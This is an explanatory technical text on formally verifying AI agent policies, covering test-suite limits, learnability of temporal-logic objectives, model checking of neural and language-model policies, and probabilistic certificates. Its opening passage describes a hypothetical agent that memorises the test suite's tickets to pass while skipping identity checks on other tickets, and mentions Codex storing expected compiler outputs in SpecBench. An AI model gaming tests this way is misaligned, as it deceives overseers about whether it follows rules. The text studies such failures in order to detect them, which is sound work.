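A test suite can fail to catch an agent that breaks the refund rule almost all the time, even though the rule has none of these difficulties. It is a safety property with a small monitor, and every violation is visible as soon as it happens.

Suppose the suite contains 200 tickets, each a fixed customer message asking for a refund that is due. The following policy stores those 200 messages and compares each incoming message with the list.

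| Position | Message is on the list | Message is not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ticket | ticket |
| 1 | verify | refund |
| 2 | refund | reply |
| 3 | reply | – |

On a listed ticket, the policy produces the same events as run A from the earlier example, which satisfies both the refund rule and the reply rule. The run also meets the ten-step deadline, because the answer comes three steps after the ticket, and satisfies the stricter refund rule, which requires a fresh check for each ticket. With the temporal formulas as its oracle, the suite therefore reports 200 passes out of 200, even though the agent pays a stranger at position 1 on any message that isn't a listed ticket.

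All 200 verdicts are correct, so a better oracle would give the same ones. The argument applies to any finite suite that omits a possible ticket. For any policy that obeys the refund rule everywhere, there can be a second policy that copies it on the suite but pays out at once on the omitted ticket. The two policies produce identical runs on the suite, so any oracle that judges runs must give them identical verdicts. Codex's table of stored compiler outputs in SpecBench had this structure. The support policy shows that the same problem remains when temporal formulas replace expected outputs.

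The formula does improve the next test. A single ticket from outside the list exposes the table, and nobody has to work out the expected answer beforehand. This depends on the failure being both a safety violation and common. If the policy left unlisted tickets unanswered forever, a new ticket would not refute the reply rule, and the tester would need the deadline. A policy that misbehaves on one message in a million would pass on most fresh samples, and how many samples are enough is a statistical question.

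The construction shows that such policies are possible, but gives no reason to expect training to produce them. It also assumes that the tester knows nothing about the policy's inner workings. A tester who knows an upper limit on the system's number of states can, in principle, do better. Bauer and colleagues note that conformance testing, which checks whether an implementation matches its specification, relies on all runs up to a length set by that limit covering every loop in the system. A table of 200 messages needs enough states to tell the messages apart, so a low enough limit would rule it out. A neural policy on a real computer also has finitely many states, but far too many for anyone to test all the runs this would require.

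### What can be learned from samples

The lookup table example depends on the tester not knowing the policy. Not knowing the environment imposes a separate limit, which *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) derives for agents that learn to satisfy a formula.

In their setting, a learner samples N transitions from an MDP whose transition probabilities it does not know, then outputs a policy. The policy's value is the probability that a run satisfies the formula φ. The standard of success, "probably approximately correct" (PAC), requires that for every ε > 0 and every δ between 0 and 1, this value is within ε of the best achievable value with probability at least 1 − δ. N may be at most polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The same algorithm must meet this standard in every MDP.

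Yang and colleagues prove that such an algorithm exists for φ if and only if φ is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed horizon H, the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. The formula "a holds now and at the next step" is finitary, but G a and F a are not, so no such algorithm exists even for a safety property as simple as G a.

The proof rests on a pair of tiny MDPs. Each has a starting state g and two further states, h and q, which a run never leaves once it has entered them. In g the agent can choose between two actions:

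| Action in g | First MDP | Second MDP |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g |
| a₂ | to q with probability p, otherwise stay in g | to h with probability p, otherwise stay in g |

Let the objective be F h, "eventually reach h". In the first MDP, an agent that always chooses a₁ succeeds with probability 1, because it can retry without limit. In the second MDP, the same agent never succeeds. The learner isn't told which of the two MDPs it is in.

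As long as it has seen no transition out of g, its data are equally likely in both. Whatever policy it outputs, the policy's success probabilities in the two MDPs add up to 1, so for ε below one half the policy can be good enough in at most one of them. In at least one MDP, then, a learner that has seen no exit fails with probability at least one half. The probability of seeing no exit in N samples is at least (1 − p)^N. A learner that is allowed to fail with probability at most δ therefore needs

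½ (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which for δ below one half means N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

With δ = 0.1, that is at least 16 samples when p is 0.1, 1,609 when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. The number of states and actions is the same in all three cases. Since p can be arbitrarily small and isn't given to the learner, no number of samples fixed in advance is enough.

The objective G ¬q, "never enter q", leads to the same bound in the same two MDPs. To extend the result to all non-finitary formulas, Yang and colleagues show that each has an accepted run that repeats a loop forever but could branch off after any number of repetitions into a rejected run, or the other way round. They then label the states of a similar pair of MDPs so that the loop corresponds to g. For example, an endless run of empty steps satisfies the refund rule, but an unverified refund after any number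 of those steps would violate it. Adding a deadline for replies doesn't make the reply rule finitary, because G still covers endlessly many tickets. One would also have to limit the length of the run.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on several published learning algorithms. On the MDPs above, they lowered p in five steps from 0.1 to 0.001 and measured how often each algorithm found a policy within 0.1 of the best. The number of samples needed to find such a policy 90% of the time rose steeply as p fell. Each algorithm eventually succeeded, but someone who doesn't know p cannot tell when it has.

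### What the theorem means for testing

Testing is easier than learning because the policy already exists, but the same pair of MDPs still poses a problem. Suppose the policy under test always chooses a₁, and the tester wants the probability that it eventually reaches h. That probability is 1 in the first MDP and 0 in the second, and the test data don't distinguish between the two MDPs until the tester observes an exit from g.

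The support agent could be in a similar position. If it had a one-in-a-million chance of making an unverified refund at each step, about 99% of 10,000-step tests would find no such refund, but over endless operation the agent would be certain to make one. A requirement about all future steps can therefore have probability 0 of being met even when nearly every test of reasonable length is clean.

A test can still refute a safety property with a single bad prefix. These problems don't affect requirements with a fixed horizon, such as "no unverified refund in the first 200 steps of a conversation". For these, we can estimate how often the agent violates the requirement from sampled runs, as long as the test conversations resemble the real ones. Since most support conversations end, adding a fixed horizon often weakens a requirement only slightly.

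The theorem is also a worst-case result over all MDPs, and extra knowledge can restore the guarantee. Yang and colleagues point to an algorithm by Brázdil and others that works if the user specifies the smallest transition probability in the MDP. In the example above, if p is known to be at least 0.001, a learner will see an exit from g within 7,000 samples with a probability above 99.9%. An engineer may be able to justify such a bound for physical equipment, but it is much harder to justify for the messages that customers write. Yang and colleagues also describe a weaker, best-effort guarantee. An algorithm by Ashok and colleagues returns a policy and whatever ε it has reached within a time limit, but that ε can be 1, which guarantees nothing.

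Finally, the theorem applies to a learner that can learn the transition probabilities only by sampling. Someone with a model that specifies those probabilities can calculate how likely a policy is to satisfy a formula, including one with an infinite horizon.

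## How can a trained policy be checked on every run of a model?

A developer with a model of the environment can compute the trained policy's action in any state of that model, and so doesn't have to rely on sampled runs. The developer can therefore use model checking, which covers every run of the model. In *Model Checking*, the lecture for their 2007 Turing Award, Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis present it as a way to check hardware and software designs. It also works for a neural policy, because after training the network is a fixed function from states to actions. This section assumes that the policy is deterministic, since checking a stochastic one also involves probabilities.

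### From queries to a verdict

For a deterministic policy π and an LTL formula φ, the check runs as follows.

1. Query π in each initial state of the model. Add every state that can follow the chosen action with positive probability, query π there too, and continue until no new states appear. The result is a transition system, a graph whose paths are exactly the runs of π in the model.
2. Translate ¬φ into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that violate φ.
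3. Form the product of the transition system and the automaton. Each product state pairs a state of one with a state of the other, so a path through the product follows a run and the automaton's progress on it together.
4. Search the product for a path that the automaton accepts. Any such path is a run that violates φ. If there is none, every run satisfies φ.

*LTL Model Checking*, a lecture from a course on applied logic, presents the automaton, the product and the search as a method for checking any transition system. Only the queries are specific to a learned policy. They replace reading the program, which would be of little use when the program is a list of network weights.

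### Catching the lookup table

The policy that stored the 200 test messages and skipped the identity check on all others passed every test. A small model that exposes this flaw needs 201 messages, the 200 from the test suite and one other. Each state consists of a message and the last event, which is *ticket*, *verify*, *refund*, *reply* or an empty *wait*. One more state represents a closed conversation, so there are 201 × 5 + 1 = 1,006 states. A run can start with any of the 201 tickets. After a reply, the conversation closes and empty steps follow forever.

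The policy reaches 804 of these states and has to choose an action in 602 of them. It makes three choices for each listed message (verify, refund, reply) and two for the unlisted one (refund, reply).

A run violates the refund rule, (¬refund) W verify, exactly when a refund occurs with no check before it. A refund and a check never occur in the same step, so the negated rule is (¬verify) U refund. The automaton for this negated rule starts in the state *unchecked* and moves as follows.

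| Current state | On verify | On refund | On anything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| unchecked | checked | violated | unchecked |
| checked | checked | checked | checked |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

Each entry below gives the last event in the model and the state of the automaton after reading it.

| Position | Listed message | Unlisted message |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ticket, unchecked | ticket, unchecked |
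| 1 | verify, checked | refund, violated |
| 2 | refund, checked | reply, violated |
| 3 | reply, checked | – |

The search reaches *violated* at position 1 and returns a run in which a refund immediately follows the unlisted message. The search needs the automaton because a model state contains only the last event. The automaton's state records whether a check came before the refund, which the model state "message 17, refund" doesn't show.

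However, the search finds this counterexample only because the model contains a 201st message. If the modeller had copied the list of messages from the test suite, the algorithm would have proved that the agent obeys the refund rule.

### Searching for cycles

Model checking can also show that a policy breaks the reply rule, G(ticket → F reply), which no finite run can show on its own. Suppose another policy handles the listed messages correctly but waits forever after any other message. The negated rule, F(ticket ∧ G ¬reply), means that some ticket arrives and no reply ever follows.

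The automaton for this formula has two states, *searching* and *unanswered*. At any ticket it can stay in *searching* or move to *unanswered*, where it can remain only while no reply comes. It is a Büchi automaton, which accepts an infinite run if some sequence of permitted moves visits an accepting state infinitely often. Its accepting state is *unanswered*. A finite product has an accepted path exactly when a run can reach a cycle that contains an accepting state, so the algorithm searches for such cycles.

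On the unlisted message, the policy waits, enters the state "message 201, wait", and waits again, which leads back to the same state. The automaton can stay in *unanswered* throughout, so this one-state cycle is a counterexample. The policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so it keeps waiting forever. Pnueli's method of deleting all the reply states would give the same answer, but the automaton method works for every LTL formula.

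*Model Checking of Safety Properties* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2010) recommends checking a safety property by searching for bad prefixes instead of cycles. This search is simpler, and a search for cycles is often infeasible on large systems. Finding a bad prefix also gives the developer a finite error trace, which is often easier to use than an infinite one. An automaton that recognises every bad prefix can be doubly exponential in size, like the monitors described earlier, so Kupferman and Vardi use one that recognises at least one bad prefix of each violating run. This automaton may report a violation slightly late. For example, a single step without p violates G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), because no next step can satisfy both q and ¬q, but the automaton has to read the next step before it reports the violation. It can also miss violations of formulas they call "pathologically safe", but they don't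 expect these formulas to appear often in practice.

### How many states?

The search takes time proportional to the size of the product. In the worst case, the automaton's size is exponential in the length of the formula. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) warns that this can make the product exponentially larger than the original system. But the automata for the support agent's rules have only two or three states, so the size of the model is the bigger problem.

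The number of states multiplies with every variable added to the model, a problem Clarke and colleagues call state explosion. Ten simultaneous conversations, each in one of five stages, can be in almost ten million combinations of stages. If a message has 200 characters, each a letter or a space, there are about 10²⁸⁶ possible messages. No algorithm can query the policy on all of them, so a modeller has to choose some messages to represent the rest.

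Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, build only the part of the MDP that the trained policy reaches, which reduces the number of states. They treat the network as a black box, so a larger network makes each query slower but doesn't otherwise complicate the check. They say earlier methods for verifying stochastic policies do not scale well to networks with many layers and neurons.

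However, black-box queries need a finite set of states. A car's speed can take any value in a range, and good decisions at 30.1 and 30.2 metres per second don't guarantee a good one at 30.15. A verifier has to analyse the network itself to cover the whole range.

### Encoding the network

Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker (2021), in *Verifying Reinforcement Learning up to Infinity*, do this for networks that control physical systems. They want to prove that the system never enters a set B of bad states, however long it runs. From the set X₀ of possible initial states, their procedure computes sets X₁, X₂ and so on, where each Xₜ₊₁ contains every state that can follow a state in Xₜ. These sets may contain states that the system can't reach, but they never omit one that it can. The procedure has a proof when it finds a k with

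Xₖ ⊆ X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ₋₁ and (X₀ ∪ … ∪ Xₖ) ∩ B = ∅.

The inclusion means step k adds no new states, so the system can never leave the sets already computed. The other condition means those sets contain no bad state.

Each set is a union of polyhedra, and the user chooses which directions their faces point. To place each face, the procedure calculates how far the system can move in that direction in one step. This calculation is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

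The whole numbers are needed for the network's ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes a weighted sum u of its inputs plus a constant, and outputs z = max(0, u). For each unit, the program contains a switch d that is either 0 or 1, together with the constraints

0 ≤ z − u ≤ M·d and 0 ≤ z ≤ M·(1 − d),

where M is larger than any value the unit can take. If d is 0, then z equals u, and u cannot be negative. If d is 1, then z is 0, and u cannot be positive. The constraints therefore describe the unit's behaviour on all inputs in a region at once.

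In one of the paper's examples, the network controls a car following another. The lead car drives at a constant 28 metres per second. The follower starts 30 to 50 metres behind at 36 metres per second, and at each step the network either accelerates or brakes. A state is bad if the distance between the cars has fallen to zero.

Whether the proof succeeds depends on the choice of directions. Rectangles were too coarse, because the computed sets included crashes. Octagons excluded the crashes but also tracked each car's position on the road. That position keeps increasing, so every step produced new states and the procedure never finished. Bacci and colleagues designed a shape that tracks the distance between the cars but not their absolute positions, which gave a proof. They applied the method to three tasks, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units and a limit of 300 seconds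 per agent.

| Task | Agents proved safe |
|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 11 of 11 |
| Cruise control, exact observations | 20 of 22 |
| Cruise control, observations off by up to 0.05 | 5 of 22 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, time step 0.001 | 4 of 6 |
| Balancing a pole on a cart, time step 0.02 | 3 of 6 |

In the cruise-control task, training episodes ended after at most 1,000 steps, so an agent could have over-fitted by learning to avoid a crash for only that long. Bacci and colleagues point out that a proof covering unlimited time shows that the agent's strategy generalises beyond the length of its training episodes.

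When the computed sets overlap with B, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states that the system never reaches. With noisy observations, the number of agents proven safe fell from 20 to 5. Bacci and colleagues attribute this drop to agents becoming unsafe under noise, but noise also enlarges the computed sets, so some of the other 17 agents may be safe.

They also tried analysing the network on its own. They worked out which observations lead to each action, then used the result as a fixed rule in the model of the car, ball or pole. This failed on every agent, either by running out of time or by giving an inconclusive answer.

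### NP-completeness

Part of this difficulty is unavoidable. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input in a given region leads a ReLU network to produce an output in a given bad region. This means that nobody knows an algorithm that answers the question quickly in every case. If we fix each ReLU as on or off, only a linear program remains, which can be solved quickly. But a network with two layers of 64 units has 2¹²⁸ on/off combinations, about 3 × 10³⁸. Solvers can rule out many combinations at once, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially.

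*Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) found flaws in earlier proofs of this result. For example, one proof relied on guessing a real-valued input without limiting how many digits it might need. The paper repairs the proofs, so the result still holds.

Most verification tools check only one decision at a time, including all but three of the entries in the comparison by Marzari and colleagues. Such a tool might check whether a robot with an obstacle ahead ever moves forward when its sensors are slightly off. Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe over a long run, as small errors add up.

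A controller applies its network again at every step, which can make the problem much harder. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study ReLU networks with at most four units per layer, where each output becomes the next input. They ask whether such a network ever enters a given region from some starting point in another. If the number of steps allowed counts towards the size of the problem, the question is NP-complete. If the limit is given in binary, so that a few digits allow millions of steps, the question is NEXP-complete, and no polynomial-time algorithm can solve it. Without any limit it is undecidable, so no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. It's therefore unsurprising that Bacci and colleagues' procedure sometimes stops without an answer and may never finish. But Bournez and colleagues construct their hard networks to simulate a general-purpose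 computer with exact arithmetic, and trained controllers may well be easier to verify.

### Language models as policies

Because black-box checking doesn't depend on the network's structure, it also works for language models. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, present what they describe as the first automated tool for this. An encoder I turns a state into a prompt, the language model f writes an answer, and a parser O extracts an action, which gives the policy

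π(s) = O(f(I(s))).

The policy is memoryless because each prompt describes only the current state. The tool queries the model in every state it reaches and builds the induced Markov chain, in which the policy has fixed every choice and only the probabilistic transitions remain. The model checker Storm then computes the exact probability that a PCTL formula refers to.

Gross and colleagues used three small tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel, a trader must not go bankrupt, and an agent on a frozen lake must cross a 4 × 4 grid without falling into one of four holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent moves in its chosen direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The formulas P(F empty), P(F bankruptcy) and P(F water) give the probability that each bad event eventually happens. The table lists these probabilities, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last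 row shows the results for a conventional network trained on each task by reinforcement learning.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into water | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result within 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
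| Mistral 7B | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Trained network | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

The language models generally did worse than the trained networks. They were small open models running on one local machine, so these results don't indicate how a current frontier model would perform. The study does show that the method works, though generating the language models' answers took most of the running time. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, needed more than four hours for the 17 states of the frozen lake.

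Mistral's score on the lake looks perfect, but under the rules described in the paper, its four states and ten transitions fit only one policy, which is to always answer "up". The agent starts in the top row, where any other answer could move it down a row. If it always answers "up", it slides back and forth along the top row, avoiding the holes but never reaching the goal.

In the taxi environment, each language model's chain has exactly as many transitions as states, so every state has a single successor and there is only one run to check. Simulating that run until a state repeated would have given the same result. A single simulation would not have been enough on the lake, where the agent may slip at every step.

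Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed, the number that determines the model's random choices, so that the model would always give the same answer to the same prompt. The verdict therefore applies to the model with that seed, and a deployed model that samples a new answer each time may act differently in the same state. The verdict also covers the encoder and parser. In DeepSeek's six-state taxi run, two answers were faulty. The parser can substitute a default action when it can't find a valid one, so it may have contributed to DeepSeek's score of 0.

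### What the guarantee rests on

Whether a proof about the model also holds for the real agent depends on several assumptions.

The model has to include everything the environment can do. Bacci and colleagues describe their agents as safe "w.r.t. a model". In the cruise-control model, the lead car never brakes, so the proofs don't cover a lead car that stops for a red light. Engineers can measure the error in a model's equations and include it as a disturbance, but customers' messages follow no known equations.

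The labels also have to match events in the world. Suppose the modeller marks a state with *verify* whenever the agent calls the identity-check tool, even if the customer fails the check. The algorithm would then approve an agent that calls the tool, ignores the result and pays, because the proof would be valid only for the labels.

The method also assumes that the policy has no memory beyond the model's state. The cycle in the reply example is a counterexample only if the agent does the same thing each time it returns to "message 201, wait". An agent that counts its waiting steps might reply after the tenth. The check can also miss violations when the agent has memory. A support agent that reads the whole conversation may base its answer on something the customer wrote earlier, and querying it on the current message alone won't reveal violations that depend on those earlier messages. The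 modeller can add the conversation to the state, but with 201 possible messages, a history of 20 messages has about 10⁴⁶ possible values.

Finally, the network that the developers analyse has to behave like the one they deploy. Retraining can change any action, so they have to repeat the check afterwards. Even with identical weights, the arithmetic may differ. The constraints used by Bacci and colleagues describe calculations with real numbers, whereas a computer rounds after each operation. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) give slightly different results, so a chip that adds the same numbers in another order can produce a different output. The network chooses the action with the highest score, so a tiny error can change the action when two scores are almost equal. Querying the deployed program on the deployed hardware largely avoids this problem, but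 only works in a finite state space. With an encoded network, the developers can instead check whether the property holds even if the network picks any action whose score is within the largest possible rounding error of the best. Some policies that pass the ordinary check will fail this one.

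## What changes when the policy chooses its actions at random?

A search for counterexamples finds violating runs regardless of how probable they are. If a stochastic support agent has a one-in-a-million chance of paying before the identity check, the search will return a violating run, just as it would for an agent that always pays first. The two agents differ only in how probable their violating runs are, so a useful check has to calculate that probability.

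Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, mention that random choice helps agents to face opponents, break symmetries and manage trade-offs. A learner also has to vary its actions to learn their effects, so many training methods routinely produce stochastic policies.

### The induced Markov chain

In state s, a policy π chooses action a with probability π(a | s), and the environment then moves to s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent takes only one action at a time, so the routes from s to s′ through different actions exclude one another, and their probabilities add up:

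P_π(s, s′) = Σ_a π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a).

These numbers are the transition probabilities of the induced Markov chain. As before, the policy has to be memoryless.

Suppose an agent is in a state called *open*, where a customer has asked for a refund and the agent has not yet checked who the customer is. The policy starts an identity check with probability 0.9, waits with probability 0.099 and pays at once with probability 0.001. A check succeeds with probability 0.8. If it fails, the state stays *open*.

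| Next state | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| checked | 0.9 × 0.8 | 0.72 |
| open | 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.099 × 1 | 0.279 |
| violated | 0.001 × 1 | 0.001 |

We can now check the PCTL formula P≥0.999[(¬refund) W verify]. Let x be the probability that a run from *open* breaks the refund rule. The run either breaks it at the next step or stays in *open* and faces the same odds again, so

x = 0.001 + 0.279x, which gives x = 0.001 / 0.721 ≈ 0.00139.

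The agent follows the rule with probability 0.99861, which is below the formula's threshold, so the formula is false. Each decision has only a 0.001 chance of going wrong, but the agent makes about 1.4 decisions on average before it leaves *open*, and it could pay too early at each one. With a threshold of 0.998, the formula would be true.

A model checker does the same for a large chain, with one unknown for each state. Before solving the equations, it searches the graph for states from which a violation is impossible and sets their unknowns to 0, because otherwise the equations can have more than one solution. For a formula that depends on earlier events, the checker first combines the chain with an automaton, as in the non-random case. The small example doesn't need a separate automaton because its states *checked* and *violated* already record those events.

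### Rare actions over long runs

Now take an action that the agent must never perform, such as deleting the customer database. Suppose the agent performs it with probability 0.001 at every step, with a fresh draw each time. The probability of at least one deletion within n steps is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

The chance of at least one deletion is about 10% over 100 steps, 63% over 1,000 and 99.995% over 10,000. On an endless run it is 1, as with the one-in-a-million chance of an unverified refund, so the agent satisfies G ¬delete with probability 0. To keep the risk over 1,000 steps below 1%, a developer would have to reduce the chance per step to about one in 100,000.

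The simple refund rule is easier to satisfy because a single identity check permanently removes the risk of breaking it, whereas under the stricter version the risk returns with every ticket. If each ticket carries the risk of 0.00139 calculated above, the agent has about a 75% chance of making at least one unchecked refund in 1,000 tickets.

These figures depend on the agent making a fresh draw at each step. An agent could instead draw only once, when the developer switches it on, and with probability 0.001 become an agent that deletes the database. It would satisfy G ¬delete with probability 0.999, however long it ran. Real agents may lie between these two cases, since a misleading phrase early in a conversation can make every later step riskier. The failure rate per step therefore determines the risk over a long run only if the steps are independent.

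An agent can satisfy a liveness property with probability 1 even if its chance of taking the required action at each step is small. Suppose an agent replies to an open ticket with probability 0.001 at each step and otherwise waits. The ticket is still open after n steps with probability 0.999ⁿ, which shrinks to 0, so the agent satisfies F reply with probability 1. This holds for every ticket, so the agent also satisfies the full reply rule, G(ticket → F reply), with probability 1. Yet the mean wait is 1 / 0.001 = 1,000 steps. Half of the customers wait about 700 steps or more, and one in twenty waits about 3,000 or more. The chance of meeting the ten-step deadline is about 1%.

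The policy in the previous section that waited forever failed the reply rule because model checking found a cycle with no reply. Adding a 0.001 chance of replying leaves that cycle in the graph. A run that goes round it forever still exists and violates the rule, but it has probability 0. The rule therefore holds with probability 1, but not on every run.

A safety property holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds on every run of the chain. Any run that violates the property begins with a finite bad prefix, and every run that begins with that prefix also violates it. Each step of the prefix has positive probability, so the prefix does too, and the property then holds with probability less than 1.

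Random action can satisfy almost any liveness requirement that has no deadline. Suppose a finite model has a path from every state to the goal, and the policy gives every action a positive probability. Then there are a number N and a probability c > 0 such that, from any state, the agent reaches the goal within N steps with probability at least c. The chance that it misses the goal for k successive periods of N steps is at most (1 − c)ᵏ, which tends to 0, so even an incompetent agent eventually reaches the goal with probability 1. For example, a program that types letters and spaces at random will eventually produce any given 20-character answer, but it will take about 4 × 10²⁸ attempts on average.

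The argument fails if the agent can enter a state it cannot leave, as on the frozen lake. Where no such state exists, requiring only that something eventually happen with probability 1 is a very weak requirement. PCTL can express a stronger one by bounding the time as well as the probability. The formula P≥0.99[F≤10 reply] rejects the agent that replies once in a thousand steps.

### Taking only the likeliest action

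Checking a deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action is simpler than checking the stochastic policy, but it can miss violations. In the small refund example, the deterministic agent would always start the identity check, and its probability of a violation would be 0 instead of 0.00139.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* gives an early comparison of the shortcut with the actual policy. Gross and Spieker trained networks on simplified versions of three games: Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road; Avoidance, in which an agent has to keep clear of two moving obstacles; and Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall while objects fall from above. For each game, they built the chain by querying the network and following every action to which it gave a positive probability. They also built the chain for the most likely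 actions alone, and a model of the game with no policy, for which the checker returns the highest probability that any policy could produce.

| Event | Likeliest action only | Actual stochastic policy | Any policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: the chicken eventually reaches the other side | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 1.0 (496 states) |
| Avoidance: a collision in fewer than 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 1.0 (15,625 states) |
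| Crazy Climber: a collision eventually | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut describes a player that no object ever hits, while the trained policy is certain to be hit. This is probably because the event has no time limit, so even a slight chance of choosing to move under a falling object eventually adds up to 1. The result doesn't show how dangerous the policy is over a game of normal length, because the probability would be 1.0 whether a collision came every ten moves or every million.

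The effects of rare actions had less time to add up in the other games. The Avoidance event has a limit of 100 steps, and a Freeway game ends as soon as the chicken gets across or a car hits it. But a developer can't infer from the time limit alone that the shortcut is safe, because the agreement also depends on what the less likely actions do in these games.

The table also shows that the stochastic policies reached as many states as the full models contain, so leaving out unreachable states no longer made the models smaller. For Crazy Climber, the actual policy took 1,313 seconds and the shortcut took 146. Almost all of that time went into building the chain rather than solving it.

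### Regions with intervals of probability

This method needs a finite set of states. For continuous quantities such as speed and distance, earlier work by Bacci, Giacobbe and Parker grouped states into regions and traced where a deterministic policy could lead. A stochastic policy is harder to handle because the network may brake with probability 0.6 in some states of a region and 0.9 in others, so no single probability describes its behavior there.

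Bacci and Parker therefore give each transition an interval of probabilities. The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process. To find the intervals, they start from the scores in the network's last layer. A function called softmax turns the scores z into probabilities:

π(a | s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b).

For each region, a mixed-integer program like the one used for deterministic networks finds the lowest and highest value of every score. Softmax is not linear, so it can't go into the program. But an action is most probable when its own score is as high as possible and the other scores are as low as possible. Suppose that within a region the score for braking lies between 1 and 2, and the score for accelerating between 0 and 0.5. The probability of braking then lies between

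e¹ / (e¹ + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62 and e² / (e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88.

The extreme scores may belong to different states of the region, so the true range can be narrower than this interval, but never wider.

The next step is to bound the probability of failure within k steps. For a region that contains a failure state, the bound is 1. For any other region, it is 0 when no steps remain. Otherwise it is a weighted average of the bounds for the regions that can come next, with the weights chosen from the intervals to make the average as large as possible. For example, if accelerating leads to a region with a bound of 0.5 and braking to one with a bound of 0, the average is largest when accelerating has its maximum weight of 0.38, so the bound is 0.19. Bacci and Parker prove that no state in the region has a probability of failure higher than this bound.

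Wide intervals for the action probabilities give useless bounds, so the procedure splits a region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen threshold within each part. To decide where to cut, it samples 1,000 states and looks for the line that best separates high probabilities from low ones.

The experiments used a bouncing ball, a car following another and an inverted pendulum, with networks of two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units. The time horizons were 20, 7 and 6 steps, typically the longest the procedure could handle within three hours. In the earlier work on deterministic policies, a successful proof covered unlimited time.

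The choice of regions had a large effect on the bounds. For the car, octagons and a threshold of 0.33 gave an upper bound of 0.031 on the probability of a crash within seven steps. Rectangles, a threshold of 0.5 and an option that merges regions to save time gave a bound of 0.62. The finer analysis took 152 minutes and the coarser one 29. For the ball with the wider range of starting positions, merging and a threshold of 0.1 gave a bound of 0.63 with rectangles and 0 with octagons. A low bound is conclusive as far as the model is accurate, but a high bound may come from a coarse analysis of a safe policy.

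### Supermartingale certificates

Step-by-step calculation takes more computation as the horizon grows. The alternative is to find a function that gives each state a number, and to prove a property of how that number changes in a single step. If the function is well chosen, the one-step property implies a property of the endless run. Such a function is called a supermartingale certificate, after the supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value.

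Suppose an agent stands some whole number of steps d from its goal. At each step it moves one closer with probability 0.6 and one further away with probability 0.4. It can wander any distance, so the model has infinitely many states, and nobody can list them. Take V(d) = d as the certificate. The expected distance after one step is

0.6(d − 1) + 0.4(d + 1) = d − 0.2.

The distance thus falls by 0.2 per step on average until the agent arrives. Since it can't fall below 0, the expected number of steps from distance 10 is at most 10 / 0.2 = 50. Here it is exactly 50, because the agent never overshoots. An agent whose expected arrival time is finite must arrive with probability 1, so this short calculation covers infinitely many states and runs of unlimited length.

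The 0.2 matters more than it may seem.

| Chance of moving closer | Probability of ever arriving from distance 10 | Expected number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | infinite |
| 0.4 | about 0.017 | infinite |

With a chance of 0.5, the agent still arrives with probability 1, but occasional very long detours make the average arrival time infinite. Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) illustrate this with a gambler who starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar on each toss of a fair coin. The gambler falls into debt with probability 1, but the expected time until then is infinite. "Eventually, with probability 1" can therefore be an even weaker guarantee than it was for the agent with a mean wait of 1,000 steps. The distance itself no longer works as a certificate, because it doesn't fall on average.

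### From reaching a goal to any temporal formula

Reaching a goal is only one kind of requirement. Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2024), in *Stochastic Omega-Regular Verification and Control with Supermartingales*, introduced the first certificate for the whole class of ω-regular properties, which includes every property that LTL can express. They describe a property by an automaton with pairs of sets of states (A, B). A run satisfies a pair if it visits A only finitely often or visits B infinitely often. The certificate is a function V that is never negative and that, on average,

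- falls by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step from a state in A but not in B
- rises by no more than some fixed M at each step from a state in B
- does not rise anywhere else.

If a run kept visiting A but stopped visiting B, V would repeatedly decrease by ε without being able to recover, so it would eventually become negative. Abate and colleagues use this intuition to prove that such runs have probability 0.

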